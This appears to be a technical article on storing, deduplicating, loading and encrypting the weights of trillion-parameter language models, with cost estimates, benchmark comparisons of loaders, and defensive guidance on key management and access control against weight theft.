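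These sums are small for an AI company, so cost alone will rarely make a developer delete anything. The $26,000 is under 1% of the unverified $4.6 million that CNBC's source gave as the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking.

By contrast, the models and datasets on Hugging Face, a public platform, grew from 0.28 PB in 2023 to more than 76 PB at the end of 2025, according to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the ZipLLM work. Storing 76 PB at the same price would cost about $20 million a year, and the total doubled in the next five months. Most research on saving space therefore uses Hugging Face's collection.

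### Storing identical data once

The simplest way to save space is to store identical files only once. The store computes a digest of each uploaded file, and if it already has a file with that digest, it records a reference instead of a second copy. Wang and colleagues measured how much space this would save across Hugging Face's public model repositories up to March 2025. Of 5.69 million files, 1.18 million were exact duplicates, often because people had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged. But the duplicates were mostly smaller files, so removing them would have saved only 0.97 PB of 11.89 PB, or 8.2%.

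Whole-file deduplication fails if even one byte differs. In an example from Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks*, someone edits a line of metadata in a multi-gigabyte model file, and Git LFS, which Hugging Face used before Xet, stores the whole file again.

Xet splits files into content-defined chunks. The software slides a small window over the file, computes a short hash of the bytes inside it at each position, and ends a chunk wherever the hash matches a set pattern. With a pattern of 16 zero bits, this happens about once every 65,536 bytes. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* gives a target size of 64 KB, with limits of 8 and 128 KB. The store identifies each chunk by its cryptographic hash and keeps only those it doesn't already have. Each boundary depends only on nearby bytes, so after an insertion the following boundaries soon fall at the same content as before, and the remaining chunks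 are identical to the old ones. Comparing fixed 64 KB blocks would not help much, because inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts the contents of every later block.

The drawback is the number of chunks, about 30 million for the 2 TB model. At the 64 bytes of bookkeeping per chunk that Wang and colleagues use, the index for this one model takes about 2 GB. They project a 12.5 TB index for the 17 PB that Hugging Face stored in 2024. Hugging Face does use chunking, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling it impractical at that scale. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) does acknowledge the problem. The smallest chunks would find the most duplicates but burden both the company's servers and its users, so Xet groups chunks into larger units for storage and transfer.

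Deduplicating whole tensors needs a much smaller index than deduplicating chunks. Current file formats list their tensors in a header, so software can find them and hash them in parallel. In a sample of 3,048 models, Wang and colleagues counted 923,000 distinct tensors and 521 million distinct chunks. Deduplicating tensors saved less space, 8.3% compared with 14.8% for chunks. One reason is that adding a few entries to a model's vocabulary table makes the whole tensor count as new, even though most of its chunks still match.

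Exact matching works well in some repositories. Both methods cut a 191 GB collection of Gemma 2 files, which differed mainly in how the uploader had quantized them, to 93 GB. But exact matching saves little space across the fifty versions of the trillion-parameter model if further training adjusted weights throughout. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 weights at 16 bits. If training changed just one weight in a thousand, at random, the chance of a chunk staying identical would be 0.999³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

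### Storing only the differences

Most models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing base model a little further. Among the surveyed models that Wang and colleagues could classify as base or fine-tuned, the fine-tuned ones took up 99.2% of the storage. A fine-tuned model's weights are rarely identical to its base model's, but they are close. The sign of a weight almost never changes, and most of the bits that differ are among the last few. Between models from different families, the differences are spread almost evenly over all 16 bits.

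BitX, the compression method in ZipLLM, exploits this with the same XOR operation that produces a parity fragment. It lines up the weights of the two models and XORs each pair. One pair from the paper looks like this:

```
                    sign   exponent   digits
base weight          1     01111000   1111110     (-0.01550)
fine-tuned weight    1     01111000   1111001     (-0.01520)
XOR                  0     00000000   0000111
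```

The weight changed by 2%, and 13 of the 16 result bits are zero. Over billions of weights this gives long stretches of zeros, which an ordinary compression program (zstd) shrinks well. To restore the fine-tuned model, the software decompresses the result and XORs it with the base model again. This recovers every bit, so the digests of the restored shards still match the manifest. Rounding the differences would save more space, but the digests would no longer match.

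Subtraction produces messier bits than XOR, though it seems more natural. The difference between these two weights is about 0.0003, which in BF16 is 0 01110011 0100000. Five of its eight exponent bits are ones, and the exponent would vary from weight to weight. XOR also works less well when a number crosses a power of two. For example, 1 01111000 1111111 and 1 01111001 0000000 are adjacent BF16 values, yet they differ in eight bits.

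ZipLLM combines several steps. It removes duplicate files, then duplicate tensors, then finds a base model for whatever is left and applies BitX. To find the base, it reads the model card, the description that an uploader may add. If the card is missing or vague, it compares the model with likely candidates and takes the one with the fewest differing bits per weight. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same 3,048 models, 43 TB in all, against methods that included ZipNN, which compresses each model by itself by grouping similar parts of the numbers:

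| Method | Space saved | Writing, GB/s | Reading, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate files | 3.2% | 27.1 | not given |
| Duplicate tensors | 8.3% | 39.7 | not given |
| Content-defined chunks | 14.8% | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| ZipNN, after removing duplicate files | 33% | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| ZipLLM | 54.1% | 5.9 | 7.9 |

The order of the steps matters. Compressing with BitX first and looking for duplicate chunks afterwards saved 48.5%, because compression hides repetitions.

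The savings are credible, but the comparison with chunking somewhat overstates ZipLLM's advantage. Wang and colleagues write that Hugging Face doesn't combine chunking with compression, but IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification of the protocol, defines a xorb as a container of compressed chunks. Hugging Face's saving is therefore probably above 14.8%. The speeds also depend heavily on the implementation and the machine. In the 2025 draft of the study, *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, chunking ran at only 52 MB/s and the new system was 27 times as fast, compared with 2.3 times in the final version.

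Some models hardly shrink. Alibaba's Qwen family has separate base models for mathematics, programming and images, and uploaders often don't record which one they started from. When ZipLLM picked the wrong relative, BitX saved little more than ordinary compression. Lan and colleagues found usable information about the base model for only 25.8% of 2.75 million repositories. A model trained from scratch has no close relative. The ZipLLM test also left out repositories that contain only small add-on files for a base model, and nearly 80% of the models in it descended from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The models tested averaged 14 GB, so the 54% figure may not hold for a 2 TB mixture-of-experts model.

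TensorDex, the successor, chooses a base for each tensor without relying on model cards. It computes a fingerprint of about 8 KB for each tensor, estimates from the fingerprints which stored tensor would give the smallest difference, and uses that one as the base, even if it belongs to a different model. For five variants of a small Qwen model, compressing each against the official base saved 29%, while picking the best partner for each saved 47%. On 2,890 models, Lan and colleagues report savings of 65.1% with a fast compressor and 70.5% with a stronger one, against 53.4% for ZipLLM. The fast compressor reads at 28.4 GB/s and the stronger one at 8.5 GB/s, though the abstract puts the faster speed next to the 70.5% savings. Both speeds are for data already in memory. From cloud storage, the fast version managed 2.0 to 4.3 GB/s, at which the 2 TB model would take 8 to 17 minutes.

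If the fifty versions compressed as well as the models in these tests, their owner would save $14,000 to $18,000 a year. But every version stored as a difference would depend on its base, so one damaged base tensor would damage every version built on it, and reading a model would mean reading parts of another. The store also has to compare versions, which it can't do once the owner encrypts each one under its own key. The savings justify these drawbacks for a platform with tens of petabytes, but a company with fifty secret models is probably better off paying the $26,000.

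### What deleting a version involves

Suppose the owner wants to get rid of version 1. Removing its entry from the registry only makes it harder to find. Deleting the 412 shards by name only adds a delete marker to each, so anyone with permission to read old versions can still download all 2 TB by version ID. AWS documents this as a feature because it also lets engineers recover from mistakes.

Deleting every version by ID clears one bucket. The weights may also be in:

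- a copy of the bucket in another region, and in backups with their own retention periods
- object versions under a lock that hasn't expired
- the local disks of nodes that once served the model
- 8-bit or 4-bit conversions, which someone may have stored under different names
- the last training checkpoint, from which anyone with the code can export version 1 again

Deduplication can also keep a deleted model's weights on disk. The store can erase a shared chunk or tensor only when no other model refers to it. If the owner keeps versions 2 to 50 as differences from version 1, then version 1 has to remain on disk in full, even if the registry no longer lists it. ZipLLM can substitute a similar model for a lost base model and store the extra differences, but it has to do this before the old base is gone.

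These practices help an engineer who has deleted the wrong files, but they also help a thief. Someone who wants a capable model needs only one of the fifty versions, and even a six-month-old release saves them most of the cost of training. Losing an older version to a thief can even be more dangerous, because a checkpoint from before safety training has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the thief has no such training to undo.

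Developers tend to update access rules for the current release but leave archived versions with their old permissions. A sensible policy is to keep the two or three versions that a rollback might need where the serving machines can read them, and to move any others worth keeping to a separate account that those machines can't read. Every remaining checkpoint gets a date on which a lifecycle rule erases the data itself. If copies have spread too far to track, an owner that encrypted every copy can still make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key.

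## How weights travel from storage to GPU memory

A node that has just started has no weights in its GPU memory and can't answer requests until it has loaded them. Engineers call this a cold start. It happens when the owner adds nodes to meet growing demand, when a node crashes, and when a new version goes live. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. The owner pays for idle GPUs during that time, so engineers have found many ways to shorten it, several of which leave extra copies of the weights close to the GPUs.

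### The steps of a cold start

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and answers requests with it. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Loading the trillion-parameter model from an object store takes six steps:

1. The node fetches the manifest and the small files, such as the configuration and the tokenizer. SGLang downloads the small files before it launches its main processes, according to SGLang's *Loading Models from Object Storage*.
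2. The engine reads the header at the start of each of the 412 shards, which lists the tensors in that shard and their positions.
3. It sends many requests at once, each for a range of bytes from one shard.
4. It collects the arriving bytes in buffers in host memory, which is the node's ordinary main memory. These buffers are usually pinned, meaning that the operating system may not move them, so a GPU can copy from them without the processor's help.
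5. The GPUs copy the data from the buffers over PCIe, the link that connects a computer's processor to its other devices.
6. Each tensor goes to the GPU that will use it. Large models usually run with tensor parallelism, in which the engine cuts each big matrix into slices and gives every GPU one slice.

The engine then compiles the model's operations into code for that type of GPU and runs trial computations to see how much memory is left for users' requests. With small models, this preparation takes much longer than loading the weights. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that loading took only 5–11% of a cold start. For a 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds and compilation took 24.4. Loading time grows much more with file size than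 compilation time does, so loading matters more for a 2 TB model.

### Reading part of a file

Step 3 requires a file format that lets a program find one tensor without reading the whole file. Most published models use safetensors. According to the format's description on docs.rs, the first 8 bytes contain a number N, the next N bytes are the header, and the rest is tensor data. The header is text that lists each tensor's name, numeric type, shape, and start and end positions.

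Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from GPT-2. The tensor `h.10.ln_1.weight` holds 768 numbers of 32 bits and runs from position 223,154,176 to 223,157,248, a span of 3,072 bytes (768 × 4). Positions count from the end of the header, so a loader adds 8 + N to get the position in the file, where N is the header's length in bytes. It can therefore read any tensor with three HTTP range requests: one for the 8 bytes that store N, one for the header, and one for the tensor.

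Reading a slice of a tensor is efficient only if the slice is contiguous in the file. Kimi K3's vocabulary table has 160,000 rows of 7,168 numbers, and the format stores it row by row. With 16-bit numbers and eight GPUs, splitting the table by rows gives each GPU one 287 MB block, while splitting it by columns gives each GPU 160,000 pieces of 1,792 bytes. Requesting these pieces one at a time would be very slow, so it is better to read the whole table and split it in memory.

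All of this requires a readable header. For this reason, *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted version of the format that leaves the header readable. Anyone who obtains such a file can still see the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

### Downloading first or streaming

Suppose a node has enough GPU memory for the whole 2 TB model and a network connection of 100 Gbit/s, or 12.5 GB/s. The transfer takes at least 2,000 / 12.5 = 160 seconds.

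A loader that first downloads the files to a local disk and then loads them has to add up three times:

- from the object store to the disk: 160 seconds
- from the disk to host memory, at 30 GB/s: 67 seconds
- from host memory to eight GPUs, each receiving 250 GB over its own PCIe link at 63 GB/s: 4 seconds

The total is 231 seconds. A streaming loader skips the disk and overlaps these transfers, moving one tensor to a GPU while a later one crosses the network. The total is then little more than the time of the slowest stage, the 160-second network transfer, and only a faster network connection would reduce it much further.

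AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports a test in which downloading a 200 GB model to a local disk took about 25 seconds and loading it from there took another 20 seconds. Streaming it directly took 25 seconds in total.

Loaders can be far slower than their links allow. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a rack of Nvidia's GB300 machines. Each GPU needed 217 GB, which the link from host memory could deliver in about 1.2 seconds. Two existing loaders took 46 and 67 seconds even though the files were already in memory. They handled tens of thousands of tensors one by one, and small transfers use little of a fast link's bandwidth. Between two GPUs in different machines, a 1 MB transfer reached 47 GB/s, while transfers above about 2 GB reached 826 GB/s.

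FlashBoot puts all of a GPU's weights into one continuous block of memory and copies the block in bulk, which takes 2.1 seconds. That excludes reading the files from disk, which a background program does in advance. The paper's headline speed-up of 50 times, for a smaller model, compares FlashBoot with the files already in memory to a loader that reads them from disk. When both have the files in memory, the speed-up is 37 times for the smaller model and 22 times for the larger one. Zhu and colleagues work for ScitiX, the company that developed FlashBoot.

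### Tests of the Run:ai Model Streamer

The Run:ai Model Streamer is Nvidia's open-source loader for streaming weights, and both vLLM and SGLang can use it. Several threads read tensors from storage into a buffer in host memory while the GPUs copy the tensors that have already been read. The buffer can be small because the streamer reuses it. An example in vLLM's *runai model streamer* limits it to 5 GiB, about 0.3% of the size of a 2 TB model. When several GPUs share a model, each can fetch part of it from storage and pass that part to the others over NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs. SGLang selects the streamer automatically when the model's address points to an object store. The streamer only accepts safetensors files.

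NVIDIA compared the streamer with two alternatives: the standard safetensors loader and Tensorizer, a loader from the cloud company CoreWeave that uses its own file format. The test used a 15 GB model and one A10G GPU on an AWS machine. The times are in seconds, with the best setting for each loader:

| Storage | Safetensors loader | Model Streamer | Tensorizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD (1,000 MiB/s) | 48.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
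| Fast SSD (4,000 MiB/s) | 47.0 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| Amazon S3 | not supported | 4.9 | 37.4 |

The safetensors loader was almost no faster on a disk with nominally four times the speed, so the disk wasn't the bottleneck. With a single thread, the streamer was nearly as slow, taking 43.7 seconds on the fast SSD. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reading many parts at once.

An independent study, *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), ranked the loaders differently. Tensorizer was consistently fastest, taking 53–60% of the safetensors loader's time, while the streamer brought only moderate gains. Except when measuring the effect of disks, the study's tests read files already cached in memory, where there is little storage delay for a streamer to hide. NVIDIA's test used an old version of vLLM and a model less than a hundredth the size of the 2 TB example. Its results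 support reading in parallel but are weak evidence for choosing the streamer over Tensorizer.

AWS tested the streamer on its p5.48xlarge machines, which have H100 GPUs and a 3,200 Gbit/s network connection. The opening of its article gives 80–460 seconds for moving 60–200 GiB of weights with default settings, but the detailed results show that these times also include compilation. AWS changed the streamer's settings and kept the compiled code on the node's disk for later launches:

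| Model | Default settings | First launch after changes | Later launches on the same node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 64–67 GiB | 82 s | 65 s | 16 s |
| Llama-4-Scout, 203 GiB | 457 s | 60 s | 32 s |

For the smaller model, the settings cut loading time from 29 to 12 seconds, and the saved code cut compilation time from 53 to 4 seconds on later launches. For the larger model, loading time fell from 423 to about 25 seconds.

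With AWS's default settings, the larger model took almost 15 times as long to load as the smaller one, though it is only three times the size. This doesn't match AWS's statement that loading time grows in proportion to file size. The default settings evidently suit large models badly, so the improvement from tuning looks bigger than it would against a sensible configuration. The tuned result is more useful and works out at 8.7 GB/s, which would load the 2 TB model in about 230 seconds if the speed held at that size. AWS sells the machines and the storage, and its article doesn't give the number of runs.

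### A trillion-parameter model on a shared file system

NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes a case closer to the running example. Engineers loaded Kimi-K2.7-Code, whose trillion parameters take up 554 GiB at 4 bits each, onto 16 H100 GPUs in two nodes. The files were on a Lustre file system in Microsoft's Azure cloud rather than in an object store. Loading took 4,575 seconds (76 minutes), although the file system was rated at 8 GB/s.

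One cause was that the default loader made small reads one after another. In a separate test with one shard, throughput rose from 228 MB/s with 128 KiB reads to 1.6 GB/s with 16 MiB reads.

The other cause was the file layout. Lustre stores data across several storage targets, each with its own disks. This file system had four, each running at about 2 GB/s. By default, each file was on a single target, so no file could be read faster than 2 GB/s. Striping divides a file into chunks and spreads them across the targets. Striping a shard over all four raised the speed of large reads from 2.0 to 6.4 GB/s.

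The engineers restriped the files in about ten minutes, checked their SHA-256 digests, and switched to the Model Streamer. Loading then took 318 seconds, about 14 times faster. NVIDIA attributes most of the gain to the streamer, and the single-shard tests support this, but it doesn't report a full load with either change alone.

Even after the fix, the model loaded at 1.9 GB/s, less than a quarter of the file system's rated speed. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take 18 minutes to load. The case shows how much a bad configuration can slow loading, but it covers only one model on one file system, and NVIDIA was measuring its own loader. The same document states that SGLang can't use the streamer, but SGLang's documentation contradicts this.

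### Supplying a thousand nodes

If 1,000 nodes each load the 2 TB model from the object store, they read 2 PB in total. The store would have to deliver 12.5 TB/s for all of them to finish in 160 seconds.

A zonal cache keeps copies of popular objects on SSDs in the same zone (a group of data centres close together) as the GPUs. In *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer*, Schuurman and Kaufman, who both work for Google, give a speed of up to 2.5 TB/s for Google's version, Anywhere Cache, but don't describe a test of that figure. At that speed, the 2 PB would still take 800 seconds, five times as long as the nodes' own connections require.

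A node that still has the shards on its own disk could reload the model in 67 seconds, but new nodes start with empty disks. Caches in host memory have the same problem. Kim and colleagues cite a study of a production workload in which 20–46% of loads found no copy in the server's memory, most often because one model was spreading to several servers.

In peer-to-peer distribution, nodes copy the weights from each other. Much of this traffic uses RDMA, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Transfer speed depends heavily on which node copies from which. When Zhu and colleagues had eight nodes copy from a single source, each GPU received 105 GB/s because all eight shared the source's outgoing link. In a chain, where each node copied from the one before it and passed the data on, each GPU received about 715 GB/s.

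A chain could also supply the thousand nodes in the example, with each node forwarding every 256 MiB chunk as soon as it arrives. Sending a chunk takes about 21 milliseconds at 12.5 GB/s, so the last node would finish about 21 seconds after the first. The whole group would be ready after about three minutes, and the object store would deliver 2 TB instead of 2 PB. One slow node would delay all the nodes behind it, so a real system would probably use many shorter chains.

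Nvidia's ModelExpress software looks for a node that is already serving the same model and copies the weights from its GPUs. If there is none, it loads them from storage. According to Nvidia's *ModelExpress*, a new replica of DeepSeek-V4-Pro received its weights and compiled code in under 10 seconds, and total start-up time fell from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. Nvidia took these measurements itself, on one model and one type of machine. Most of the remaining start-up time goes to other steps, so even faster transfers would help little.

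Weights need to move even faster during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks on one set of GPUs while another set adjusts its weights, so new weights have to cross the network after every step. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. Existing software could take tens to hundreds of seconds because it gathered the weights on one GPU and sent them out through that GPU's network card. With fabric-lib, every training GPU sends its part directly to the GPUs that need it.

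Kim and colleagues had servers read a single copy of the weights from a shared pool of memory. This, together with reusing compiled code and preparing software in advance, cut cold-start times from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. They tested it with two servers and an emulated pool, so its performance on real shared-memory hardware is unknown.

Direct storage-to-GPU transfer, which Nvidia calls GPUDirect Storage, copies files from a local disk into GPU memory without going through host memory. In the 2 TB example, this would save little time, because copying from host memory takes only 4 seconds and overlaps with the slower stages. But it reduces the processor's work and avoids leaving weights in host memory. If the files are encrypted, something other than the processor has to decrypt them.

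### Why a load is slow or wrong

A slow load often produces no error message, so engineers have to work out the cause from its symptoms.

If the network card is mostly idle during a load, there are probably too few requests in flight. AWS's *Horizontal Scaling and Request Parallelization for High Throughput* recommends one concurrent request for every 85–90 MB/s. At that rate, filling a 100 Gbit/s connection would take 140 to 150 concurrent requests, and loading 2 TB with one request at a time would take more than six hours. The rule is conservative, since each of the 17 connections in one of AWS's streamer tests carried about 300 MB/s. But a loader may keep fewer requests in flight than its settings suggest. On another machine, AWS found only one or two of the streamer's 64 connections active at any time, because each thread waited for one range before requesting the next. Sending all the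 requests at once instead of one at a time raised throughput from 6 Gbit/s to 33–39 Gbit/s on a card rated at 40.

Splitting files into smaller pieces doesn't fix this. In AWS's test, 256 MiB pieces were no faster than 4 GiB pieces, because the same threads made more requests in sequence.

When nearly all shards arrive quickly and the load then hangs, the cause is probably a few slow requests. AWS found that about 10% of requests to S3 take two to three times as long as the median. With 412 shards, some will almost certainly be slow, and the model can't start until the last one arrives. AWS therefore cancels and resends requests that fall below a minimum speed.

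If one node loads quickly but fifty together are slow, they probably share a bottleneck. In a private network on AWS, traffic to S3 may pass through a NAT gateway, a device that connects private machines to outside services. AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* gives the gateway's limit as 100 Gbit/s for all nodes together. At that speed, loading the 2 PB for a thousand nodes would take 44 hours. A direct route to S3 avoids this limit and is free, but the owner has to set it up. If S3 itself is the bottleneck, it returns HTTP 503 errors. AWS recommends counting these errors to find out which objects are affected.

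On AWS, if the cache path doesn't lead to the node's fast disk, the system creates a folder on the main disk instead, without warning. Reads from the main disk run at about 1 GB/s, so reloading a 2 TB model would take 33 minutes.

A stale cache causes wrong results as well as delays. A node that caches weights by label and doesn't check the digest can keep loading an old version. It starts quickly and seems healthy, so the error is easy to miss. Cached compiled code becomes invalid when the model, the type or number of GPUs, or the version of PyTorch (the library underneath the engine) changes. Using it anyway causes recompilation at best and a crash at worst.

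Peer-to-peer copies can fail when the source node shuts down. In FlashBoot, references to that node's memory become invalid, and the other nodes have to fetch new ones. If a transfer breaks off halfway, ModelExpress resets the model before trying another source, so that it never serves a partly loaded model.

### Fast links and leftover copies

A connection that lets a node load 2 TB in 160 seconds also lets an intruder on that node copy the model just as quickly to another internal machine. Limits on traffic leaving the data centre don't slow such a copy, and throttling the internal network would make every cold start slower.

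Fast loading also leaves copies in places that the object store's access rules don't cover. Disk caches on 1,000 nodes hold 1,000 complete copies of the weights. FlashBoot's background program keeps the weights in host memory for the next start. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, builds a second copy of the model in the training machines' main memory to convert the weights before sending them. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving weights in GPU memory after a model stops running, because the next request may well be for the same model. On a machine that several customers share, one customer's weights can then still be in GPU memory when another customer's program starts.

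In peer-to-peer distribution, every serving node can supply the weights to others. An object store can check and log each download, but RDMA bypasses the source machine's processor, so ordinary software on that machine may have no record of the copy. In FlashBoot, all participating nodes run under the same user account, and a node needs only a 64-byte reference to read another's weights. An intruder who takes over that account on one node could probably read the weights from other nodes without contacting the store.

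Streaming weights from the object store is safer than caching them on disk because it leaves no files behind and needs only a small buffer in host memory. In AWS's test, streaming a 200 GB model took only about 5 seconds longer than loading it from the node's disk. For the 2 TB model on a 100 Gbit/s connection, streaming instead of caching would add about 90 seconds to each restart, which is a reasonable delay for weights that have to stay secret.

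## Encryption and access control for stored weights

A deployed model has copies in storage buckets, backups and node caches, and its owner can't guard them all equally well. Encrypting a copy makes it useless to anyone without the key. Even for a trillion-parameter model, the owner then has a few kilobytes of keys to guard and must decide which people and machines may use them.

### Encrypting one shard

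Large stores use envelope encryption: they encrypt the data with one key, the data key, and encrypt that key with another, the wrapping key. A key management service holds the wrapping key. Publishing one 4.86 GB shard takes four steps:

1. The exporting machine asks the service for a data key. The service generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one encrypted ("wrapped") with the wrapping key.
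2. The machine encrypts the shard with the readable data key.
3. It uploads the encrypted shard and stores the wrapped data key next to it, for example in the object's metadata.
4. It erases the readable data key from its memory.

A node that needs the shard downloads it and sends the wrapped data key to the service. The service checks the node's identity against its policy and logs the request. If the policy allows it, the service returns the unwrapped data key, and the node decrypts the shard.

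The wrapping key stays inside the service, typically in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. These devices are far too slow to encrypt 2 TB, but here they only process one 32-byte data key per shard. The owner can also replace the wrapping key by rewrapping the 412 data keys (13 KB), without re-encrypting the model. A thief who already has the data keys could still use them to decrypt the shards. To prevent that, the owner has to re-encrypt the shards with new data keys, which doesn't protect any copies the thief has already taken.

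If 1,000 nodes start at once and each has 412 keys to unwrap, the service gets 412,000 requests. To avoid this, the exporting machine can encrypt the list of data keys with one more key and have the service wrap only that key. Each node then makes one request.

The usual cipher for the shard itself is AES-256-GCM. AES encrypts 16-byte blocks with a 256-bit key. In GCM, the software feeds AES a nonce (a number it must never reuse with the same key) followed by a counter, and XORs the output with the data. The shard takes about 304 million blocks. The 32-bit counter limits one message to about 69 GB, so the shard fits, but the whole model in one file would not.

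Reusing a nonce with the same key can expose secret weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model and encrypts a public shard and its secret fine-tuned version with the same key and nonce. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels out the AES output and leaves the XOR of the weights. Anyone who has the public shard can then compute the secret one. Encrypting every shard with a new data key prevents this.

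GCM is an authenticated cipher, which also produces a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext and the key. If someone changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches. But with a single tag for the whole shard, the loader can't check anything until the last byte arrives, which doesn't suit a loader that streams tensors or reads only part of a file. It is better to encrypt the shard in segments of, say, 1 MiB, each with its own nonce and tag, so that the loader can check each segment as it arrives. This adds 4,635 tags, or 74 KB. Using segments also lets the owner encrypt the header that lists the tensors, because the loader can decrypt the first segment to find the rest.

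Modern processors have instructions for AES, and one core can usually decrypt a few gigabytes per second. Decrypting weights as they arrive over a 100 Gbit/s connection therefore takes several cores, but it need not slow loading.

### Who can still read the weights

With server-side encryption, the object store receives readable data, encrypts it before writing it to disk, and decrypts it for every authorised reader. With client-side encryption, the exporting machine encrypts the shards before uploading them, so the store only ever has ciphertext. The difference matters for some attackers and not for others:

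| Who tries to read the weights | Server-side, provider's key | Server-side, owner's key in the cloud account | Client-side, key service outside the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | No | No | No |
| Storage operator's staff | Possibly, since the store handles readable data and keys | Possibly, while the store is encrypting or decrypting | No |
| Administrator of the owner's cloud account | Yes, with an ordinary download | Yes, if they can give themselves key rights | No, unless they also control the key service |
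| Compromised node with rights to read and unwrap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Server-side encryption with the provider's key mainly protects against stolen or badly discarded disks. It doesn't protect against a leaked password, because the store decrypts the shards for anyone who logs in with it. If the owner controls the key, an intruder also needs permission to use that key. Client-side encryption offers more protection, but only if different people run the key service and the bucket, so that no single administrator can change the rules for both.

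No choice in the table stops the compromised node, which has to be able to read the weights to do its job.

### The order of compression, encryption and coding

The store should remove duplicates, compress what is left, encrypt it, and then apply the erasure code.

Encryption has to come after deduplication and compression because good ciphertext looks random, with no repeated patterns for a compression program to shorten. Deduplication also fails if each upload has its own key. Two identical 4.86 GB shards encrypted with different data keys become two unrelated files with different digests, so the store keeps all 9.72 GB. Storing one version as its difference from another fails for the same reason.

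Some systems use convergent encryption, in which the key is a digest of the data, to deduplicate encrypted files. Identical files then have identical keys and ciphertexts, so the store can find duplicates without reading the files' contents. But anyone who has a file can compute its ciphertext and check whether the store contains it. An outsider couldn't guess secret weights this way, but could find out which public model a company had built on.

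The store applies the erasure code after encryption so that repairs don't need keys. A machine that rebuilds a lost fragment works only with ciphertext, and so does the background program that looks for damaged blocks. If the store applied the code to the unencrypted weights and then encrypted each fragment separately, every repair machine would need permission to decrypt the model.

### Deleting a model by destroying its key

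If every copy of an old version is encrypted, destroying the wrapping key makes them all unreadable, including copies the owner has forgotten. This works even on copies that a retention lock prevents anyone from deleting. Each version needs its own wrapping key, because destroying a shared key would make every version that uses it unreadable.

The method fails if any readable copy of the weights or the keys remains. A node may have cached decrypted shards, someone may have stored a 4-bit version encrypted with another key, and the key service may have its own backups.

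Losing the key by accident has the same effect as destroying it on purpose. With a 10+4 erasure code, the more careful estimate of the yearly risk of losing the model's 200 stripes was about 2 in a trillion. If the chance of losing the key were 1 in 10,000 a year, losing the key would be 50 million times more likely than losing the stripes. More parity would not help, because the store would still hold 2 TB of intact ciphertext that nobody could decrypt.

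An attacker who gains the right to delete keys can destroy a model, or threaten to, without touching its shards. Key services therefore usually impose a waiting period before deletion, which is 7 to 30 days at Amazon. During that time the key doesn't work, so anything that still depends on it fails visibly and the owner can cancel the deletion. For important models, the owner should also keep a backup of the key outside the service, split with Shamir's scheme so that, for example, any three of five people can restore it. Those people need to practise the recovery, since an untested backup may not work. They also have to destroy their shares when the owner wants to destroy the model permanently.

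### Who gets which rights

The safest policy is least privilege, which gives each person and program only the rights its task requires. For weights, the most useful division is between permission to read stored objects and permission to unwrap keys. A backup program needs to copy shards but not decrypt them, and an engineer who manages keys doesn't need to download shards. An intruder who takes over one of these accounts gets either the ciphertext or the keys, but needs both to read the weights.

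Machines should authenticate with short-lived workload identities. In older setups, an engineer puts a permanent password or access key in a configuration file, where it can end up in a backup or a code repository and still work years later. With a workload identity, the platform that started the machine confirms the identity of the program running on it, and an identity service issues a credential that expires after, say, an hour.

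Some actions are rare and dangerous enough to need approval from a second person:

- giving a new person or program the right to unwrap a key
- copying the weights to another account
- scheduling the deletion of a key
- changing the approval rule itself

Without the last item, one administrator could switch off the rule and do the rest alone. Two-person approval is unsuitable for routine loads, because nobody can sensibly review 1,000 node starts a day. It also works only if the second person reads the request.

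Encryption and access control are easier to manage with few central copies, since each additional bucket has its own access rules that someone can misconfigure. A reasonable target is one primary copy and one backup, with all other copies temporary.

Logs are a reliable record of who used these rights only if the people and machines they record can't edit them. The store and the key service should send their logs to a separate account under a write-once lock. Comparing the two logs can also expose a theft in progress. If an identity reads all 412 shards and never unwraps a key, it may be collecting ciphertext. If it unwraps a key without reading any shards, it may have obtained the ciphertext elsewhere, although a node restarting from an encrypted local cache looks the same in the logs.

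### A policy for one GPU node

A policy for a node that serves version 2 of the model could look like this:

```
identity   serving node, example-model, production
lifetime   1 hour, renewed while the node is in service
read       example-model/v2/*
unwrap     with the wrapping key for example-model v2 only
network    requests from the serving network only
denied     everything else, including writing, deleting,
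           reading other versions or checkpoints,
           and changing policies or logs
```

Suppose an intruder steals the node's credential. If they use it from outside the serving network, the store and the key service reject their requests. They can't read version 1 or the 14 TB checkpoints, replace a shard, or erase the evidence.

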